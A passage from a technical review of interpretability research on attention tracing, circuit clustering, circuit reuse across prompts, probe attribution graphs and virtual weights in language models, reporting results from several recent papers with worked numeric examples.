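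Lorsa has also been hard to train. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that a substantial fraction of its parameters were dead, meaning they did nothing useful. The paper suggests that random starting values are partly responsible, because the outputs of real attention heads occupy only a small part of the available space. When the researchers started each group of units within the space used by the corresponding head, and copied that head's query and key weights, far fewer parameters were dead and the reconstruction improved.

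Another approach is to change the model so that fewer attention weights matter. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this by training an existing model further to make its attention sparse. It compares ten pruned attribution graphs from such a model with graphs from ordinary GPT-2, on tasks such as continuing a range of years. Accounting for 90 percent of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. In one case, five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80 percent, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model.

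Fewer relevant heads also means fewer frozen values to check on another prompt. An explanation that depends on five heads instead of forty needs an eighth as many attention equations for the same number of positions. But the explanation describes the retrained model, which may not do the task the same way as the original model.

### Tracing attention without a substitute model

Some recent methods use only the original model and a single run, so they don't require training a substitute, which might compute things differently. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace credit backward from the predicted word through the attention scores and the copied information. They measure how strongly an earlier component affects a head's pattern by taking the standard deviation of that component's contributions to the scores across positions, so a component that raises every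 score equally gets a value of 0.

The test prompts were sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Alice". In GPT-2 small, the method gave "Alice" the most credit on 97 of 100 prompts. In the Pythia family of open models, it did so on every prompt for the versions with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Crediting "Alice" is weak evidence on its own, because a method that credits whichever word the model copies would do the same. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the two mentions of "Bob". The first kept strong credit for promoting its own name, while the second lost it. This fits earlier research on GPT-2 small, which found that the model detects the repeated name and suppresses it. The pattern disappeared in control sentences with three different names. The method also recovered the three connections between heads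 that the earlier research described.

*Attention as a Routing Graph* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) uses an even simpler procedure. They score each connection between two positions by multiplying its attention weight by the length of the vector it copies. Starting from the last token, they keep the 15 strongest incoming connections and repeat this for a few steps, working backward. They then turn off the selected connections and compare the damage with that from turning off random sets of the same size.

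On repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, turning off the selected connections lowered the correct word's logit by 4.42 on average, compared with 0.09 for random ones. On the task with two names, the model's preference for the right name fell by 5.30, compared with 0.13. The selected connections had a larger effect than the random ones on all 100 prompts in each task. In GPT-2 medium, they did not on 19 of 100 prompts with repeated sequences and 12 of 100 with two names.

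Building the sketch takes one run of the model, while disabling every head in turn takes 145. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that the large differences partly reflect an uneven comparison. The selected connections carry much more attention than random ones, so turning them off disturbs the model more, whether or not they form the right route. A fairer control would turn off random connections with the same total attention, but the researchers have not measured how much of the gap would remain.

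## Comparisons across many prompts

The experiments so far changed something inside a model and observed its response on the same prompt. A more direct way to learn whether one prompt's explanation holds for others is to explain many prompts separately and compare the results. This requires a method efficient enough to run thousands of times and a criterion for counting two explanations as the same.

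### Which signals make a head attend

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, a method that explains why attention heads attend where they do. It needs one run of the original model and no transcoder. For a head that attends strongly to some position, ACC++ searches for the incoming information that the head would have to lose to stop attending there.

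A head's score for two positions depends on the matrix W_QK. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple matching rules:

score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k · (x_i · u_k) · (v_k · x_j)

Rule k multiplies the reading position's component along the direction u_k by the other position's component along v_k, and σ_k sets the rule's strength. Because the residual stream is a sum, each earlier head or MLP adds its own share along each direction. Franco and colleagues treat one such share as a candidate signal. The effects of all the candidates add up to the exact scores. The search then has three steps:

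1. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight. The ranking uses integrated gradients, a technique that adds up each candidate's effect as the scores grow from zero to their real values.
2. Remove the highest-ranked candidate and recompute the weight.
3. Repeat until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

In an invented example, a head can read from ten positions and the threshold is 0.25. A signal from an earlier head adds 3 to the score of the chosen position, and a signal from an MLP adds 1. The other nine positions score 0, so the weight on the chosen position is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) = 0.86. Removing the earlier head's signal lowers the weight to e / (e + 9) = 0.23, which is below the threshold, so the search stops with that signal alone.

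ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer and repeats the search for each earlier head that sent a signal. It does not trace what caused an MLP to send one. An older version, which approximated softmax linearly, found an average of 639 connections per prompt in GPT-2 Small on the task described below. ACC++, which recomputes softmax after each removal, found 154.

Requiring a weight to stay at or above 0.25 resembles a branch condition, because it is an inequality that a range of inputs can satisfy. It has the same form as the condition for a position to receive 90 percent of the attention, with a limit of 3 instead of 1/9. But the researchers choose the threshold, and the model does nothing special at 0.25. The weight could fall from 0.86 to 0.30 without crossing the threshold, and the head's output would still change a great deal. The removed signals also show only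 one way to break the condition on this prompt, and don't describe all the inputs that satisfy it.

### One task, several circuits

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ on sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, which the model should complete with the recipient's name. Here are two examples:

- "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" (Justin)
- "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" (Kelly)

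The recipient's name comes first in one sentence and second in the other. The researchers combined these two name orders with 15 wordings and wrote 100 prompts for each combination, 3,000 in all. For each of three models, they traced a circuit on every prompt that the model answered correctly. They described a circuit as a set of items, each consisting of a connection and the direction it uses, and measured how far apart two circuits are:

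distance = 1 − (items in both circuits) / (items in either circuit)

If two circuits have 150 items each and share 100 of them, they have 200 distinct items in total and a distance of 0.5. The researchers then grouped the prompts by repeatedly merging the two closest groups.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller clusters that mostly followed the wording. Neither pattern was clear in Gemma-2 2B. The names, places and objects varied within the clusters, which fits the prediction that prompts should have similar graphs if they differ only in the words that heads copy. But the theory doesn't explain why name order should matter more in GPT-2 Small and wording more in Pythia-160M. An analyst who had the circuit for only one prompt would not have known which of these changes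 would affect it more.

For GPT-2 Small, the researchers could identify how the two clusters differ. In both, one head in a late layer copies the recipient's name to the answer. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head uses this signal to find the name. The signal can't be used to find Justin, who comes first, so the circuit relies on more general signals about sentence structure. A language model wrote these labels, and the researchers call them suggestive. The difference doesn't depend on the labels, because the signals that the copying head receives at the end of the prompt point in partly opposite directions in the two clusters.

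Separate clusters need not mean separate mechanisms. In Pythia, the researchers compared a typical circuit for "working at the store" with one for "commuting to the station" and found them highly similar. One difference was that a head also attended at the second "to", perhaps because the longer wording contains two and the model has to tell them apart. The distance formula counts every extra connection as a difference, however little it matters. The threshold can also exaggerate differences. If a head's weight is 0.26 on one prompt and 0.24 on another, a threshold of 0.25 includes the head and everything that feeds it in the first circuit but not the second.

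### Three meanings of "the same explanation"

Franco and colleagues compared the same prompts at three levels of detail. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLPs, 10,296 possible connections between them, and 658,944 combinations of a connection and a direction. The clusters became clearer as the level of detail increased. Two prompts can therefore share an explanation in one sense and not in another:

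- **The same components.** The same attention heads and MLPs matter on both prompts.
- **The same features.** The same learned directions are active and affect the answer.
- **The same signals.** The same components send information to each other along the same directions.

The researchers ran the model mGPT on a multilingual version of the naming task, with 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Most of the same heads and MLPs took part in all four languages, so an explanation that lists components would carry over from English to French. An explanation that lists signals would carry over only in part, because the signals clustered first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and the genetic distance of the languages was 0.88, but it is based on only six pairs of languages.

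### Consistent or specific

An explanation can also hold on other prompts because it is too general to explain any of them. For example, "the model uses its MLPs" is true of nearly every prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore measured both how well circuits carry over within a task and how well they distinguish one task from another. They studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the naming task, questions about the colors of objects, and two sets of science questions.

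For each of 1,000 examples per task, they compared the prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, such as the same sentence with the names swapped. They estimated each unit's importance by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient, which shows how sensitive the answer's probability is to that unit. The most important 10 percent of units formed the example's circuit, and the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits formed the task's circuit. The researchers then calculated two numbers:

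- **Reuse** is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when the researchers remove its own circuit, minus the average loss when they remove the other tasks' circuits.

With whole heads and MLPs as units, median reuse was 88.6 percent, but the specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points. With single MLP neurons, reuse was 3.9 percent and the gap was 29.4 points. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also tested features from sparse autoencoders:

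| Unit | Reuse within a task | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 91 to 100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The high reuse of components is less impressive than it looks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs and 208 heads, and each example's circuit can hold 24 of these components. On addition, MLPs filled an average of 23.7 of the 24 places. If every circuit contains nearly all the MLPs, the circuits will match whatever the model is doing, and removing any one circuit will damage every task.

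The choice of method also mattered. Li and Subramani scored components on the same task with two different methods, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.56 when they used one of these methods on two different tasks. Some of what two explanations have in common may therefore come from the method that produced them.

Feature reuse was 41 percent on addition but only 2 to 5 percent on logic and the science questions. It also depended on the cutoff: when the researchers counted only features that appeared in at least three quarters of a task's examples, reuse was at most 8.4 percent on any task. A list of features from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to which features matter on the next, even within a task that looks uniform to a person.

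On the naming task, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Removing all of them left Gemma's accuracy at 100 percent. Removing the top 10 percent of each example's own features instead reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. The comparison is uneven because the top 10 percent is about 1,000 to 3,000 features, and removing more features would do more damage regardless of which ones they were. This doesn't affect the first result, that the model can do the task without the shared features.

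### What a shared core contains

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. A linear probe is a simple classifier that measures how far a model's activations point in one direction, such as one that separates toxic texts from harmless ones. Palit and colleagues built attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder as usual, but used the probe's score as the output node instead of the next word. Such a graph explains why the model's activations represent a text as toxic, even if the model then writes something harmless.

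Palit and colleagues compared the graphs of 100 prompts for each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The graphs shared a core but differed outside it. In Gemma-2-2B, the features that best predicted a probe's score appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature. The researchers see this as evidence that many different circuits converge on one mechanism for each concept.

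A feature that appears on only a few prompts can't predict much about the others, so a search for good predictors will favor common features. A random feature, by contrast, is rarely active, so a large ratio is easy to reach.

Looking at what the common features respond to is more informative. One of the main toxicity features appeared in about half of the prompts and fits the concept well, since it responds to insults about a person's mental capacity. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to respond to the type of text. A feature for reasoning appeared in 71 prompts and in none of the prompts that only required recalling a fact. It responds to choices between two options, such as "formal or casual", which are typical of the wording of that dataset's reasoning questions.

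Li and Subramani's shared features for the naming task also seemed to represent the template. A core that recurs across a dataset may therefore reflect the prompts' shared wording and format without including the step that determines the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to write prompts that keep the concept but change the format.

Palit and colleagues also compared their graphs with ordinary graphs of the same prompts. Removing the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features found only in the ordinary graph changed the next word every time but changed the toxicity score by less than 1 point. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features in the probe's graph changed the next word on a quarter of the prompts. Two quantities in the same run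 can therefore have largely different explanations, so an analyst has to specify which quantity an explanation is for before asking whether it holds for another prompt.

### Grouping features makes explanations look more general

Groups of related features recur on more prompts than single features do. Suppose a group has ten features, and each is active on a random 20 percent of prompts. The chance that at least one is active on a given prompt is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. With 20 features, it is 99 percent. An analyst could then report that the group is active on nearly every prompt, although each feature is active on only a fifth of them.

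This can be a fair description of what the model does. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group the features in Gemma-2-2B's graphs by short descriptions of each feature. They tested the method on 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, each with a different state or country as the intermediate step. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 graphs. Two others contained features for that step that the method had not grouped, and in the remaining one, the pruned graph contained no such features.

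The graphs share a step in which the model works out the state or country, though the features involved presumably differ, since features for Texas would play no part in a question about France. Patel and colleagues changed the groups' activations and confirmed that this step matters. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it, even on questions that the model had at first answered wrongly.

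The result would be stronger with a check against groups that only appear to fit. The language model that did the sorting was given the question and Gemma's three most likely answers, so it could infer which intermediate step to look for. Patel and colleagues did test random groups in a separate comparison, and these scored close to chance when another model matched their descriptions to texts. On arithmetic problems, the labels were too coarse to capture the mechanism that earlier work had found. A label like "numbers" would apply to every sum but would not distinguish features for the last digit from features for the approximate size.

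Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by what they do in the circuit instead of by descriptions. For each neuron on each prompt, they calculate how much every input word contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. If p is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and q the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, the similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean:

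similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

For p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects therefore don't count as similar.

Arora and colleagues then average the similarity over the prompts in which both neurons appear. If two neurons never appear together, their similarity is 0. A Texas neuron and a California neuron could therefore play the same role on different prompts and still have a similarity of 0, although the clustering step may connect them through other neurons. This makes ADAG stricter than grouping neurons by description, so the two methods could lead to different conclusions about how general a mechanism is.

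### Contrasting prompts

A second prompt can help an analyst find features that are inactive on the first prompt but still matter there. Claude 3.5 Haiku can name the sport Michael Jordan played, but when asked about an invented person, Michael Batkin, it says it can't answer. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin and appear in his graph, so the analyst knows to add them to Jordan's.

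This is much like negating a branch condition to reveal a path that the original run did not take. A concolic tool, however, records the condition and uses a solver to find the new input. Here, a person has to think of asking about an unknown name, such as Batkin, to know to check these features.

Two prompts also tend to differ in many ways unrelated to the question. Friedman and Song (2026) measured this problem in a related kind of comparison in *Circuit-Diff*, keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model, for instance by editing its weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They built graphs for Gemma-2-2B before and after each edit with the same transcoder. Across 500 such edits, 94.4 percent of the nodes in the edited models' graphs counted as new, even though each edit changed only one fact.

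To find the relevant nodes, Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on prompts about other subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same. They kept only the nodes whose change exceeded 99 percent of the changes on those prompts, which left 14 percent of the nodes. They then amplified the highest-ranked 5 percent of these in the original model, which raised the logit of the new answer by 8.2. Amplifying the same number of nodes chosen only for their influence in the graph raised it by 4.9, but those nodes worked better for suppressing the old answer.

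The transcoder may account for some of the new nodes. Friedman and Song did not retrain it for the edited models, and the typical replacement score fell by about 0.3 on the edited prompts. Comparing two prompts in the same model avoids this problem, but an analyst would still need a baseline. For Jordan and Batkin, the baseline could be the difference between the graphs of two equally famous athletes.

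The choice of contrast also determines what the analyst can find. Li and Subramani score a feature's importance by contrasting two prompts, so a feature with the same activation in both scores zero. For science questions, their altered prompt reorders the answer choices. This contrast highlights how the model finds the right letter, but features that recall the scientific fact may cancel out because the model needs them for both prompts.

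### Weights that apply to every prompt

Instead of collecting more prompts, researchers can look for the part of an explanation that doesn't depend on the prompt. One such part is the virtual weight, the fixed number by which a source feature s affects a target feature t straight through the residual stream:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · e_t

As in the edge formula, d_s,ℓ is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ and e_t is the target's encoder vector. An analyst can calculate the weight once and reuse it, as a concolic tool does with a function summary. But the weight is a less complete summary, because it omits both the conditions under which the source or target is active and everything that attention heads carry between positions.

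Ameisen and colleagues found that virtual weights are often harder to interpret than attribution graphs because of interference. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular, and nearly every pair of features has some weight between them. For example, the dot product of two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. With 10 million such features, about 7,000 would have an accidental weight above 0.05 to any given target. A real connection with a weight of 0.05 couldn't be distinguished from these by weight alone, even if none of those features was ever active at the same time as the target.

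An analyst can reduce this problem by taking into account how often the features are active together:

corrected weight = w(s→t) · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

In this formula, a_s and a_t are the activations, and E is the average over a large collection of texts. The result is the source's average contribution to the target, with more weight on texts where the target is strongly active. Suppose the target's activations on four texts are 2, 0, 1 and 0, and that two sources each have a virtual weight of 0.1. One source has activations of 3, 0, 3 and 0, so its corrected weight is 0.1 × 2.25 / 0.75 = 0.3. The other has activations of 0, 4, 0 and 4. It is never active when the target is, so its corrected weight is 0.

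This removes accidental connections, but it can also remove suppressive ones. If features for familiar names always switch the "can't answer" features off completely, the two groups are never active together, and the corrected weight between them is 0. The connection that explains why the model answers questions about Michael Jordan would disappear. The correction also depends on which texts are collected, so a connection that matters only for a rare phrase may look negligible.

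Ameisen and colleagues had more success with virtual weights on a narrow task, adding small numbers. There are only 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, so the model can be run on all of them. An analyst can then ignore every feature that is off on every problem, which removes most of the interference.

Running every problem also shows exactly which problems activate a feature. On a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other, the problems that activate a feature for one sum form a diagonal line. A feature for first numbers that end in 6 produces ten parallel stripes, and a feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 produces 100 evenly spaced points.

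The graph for 36 + 59 shows this last kind of feature and its effect on a feature for sums ending in 5, but only for that problem. The virtual weight between the two features is the same for all 100 problems. This weight and the grid together support a general statement about part of the mechanism, which is that whenever the numbers end in 6 and 9, the model's features promote a sum ending in 5. The statement has a condition and a result, like one case of a function summary. The researchers could make it because they could list every input in the task, which they could not do for questions about people or cities.

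### Pooling graphs

When researchers cannot list every input, they can combine the graphs from a sample of prompts. Li and Subramani, for example, build task circuits by keeping whatever appears in at least half of the examples. Friedman and Song released a tool that pools each feature's score over several phrasings of the same fact, but they did not evaluate it.

Pooling works best if the prompts share a mechanism. On half of the naming prompts, GPT-2 Small uses the signal for the second item in a pair, and on the other half it uses more general signals. An average over both halves would contain all these signals at about half their strength and describe neither kind of prompt correctly. If the pooled graph kept only signals that appear in at least half of the prompts, a few more examples of one name order could determine which signals it kept. When a concolic tool merges two paths, it keeps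 the test that separates them in the formula. A pooled graph would need a similar record of which prompts each connection came from.

Franco and colleagues avoid this mixing by clustering the prompts and representing each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in that cluster. Because that circuit comes from a real prompt, it can't combine steps that never happen together. It may still lack a step needed for other prompts in the cluster.

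The clusters also suggest when it is safe to pool rephrasings. In GPT-2 Small, prompts with different wordings but the same name order had similar circuits, so pooling them would mostly remove noise. In Pythia-160M, the clusters followed the wording, so pooling would combine distinct circuits.
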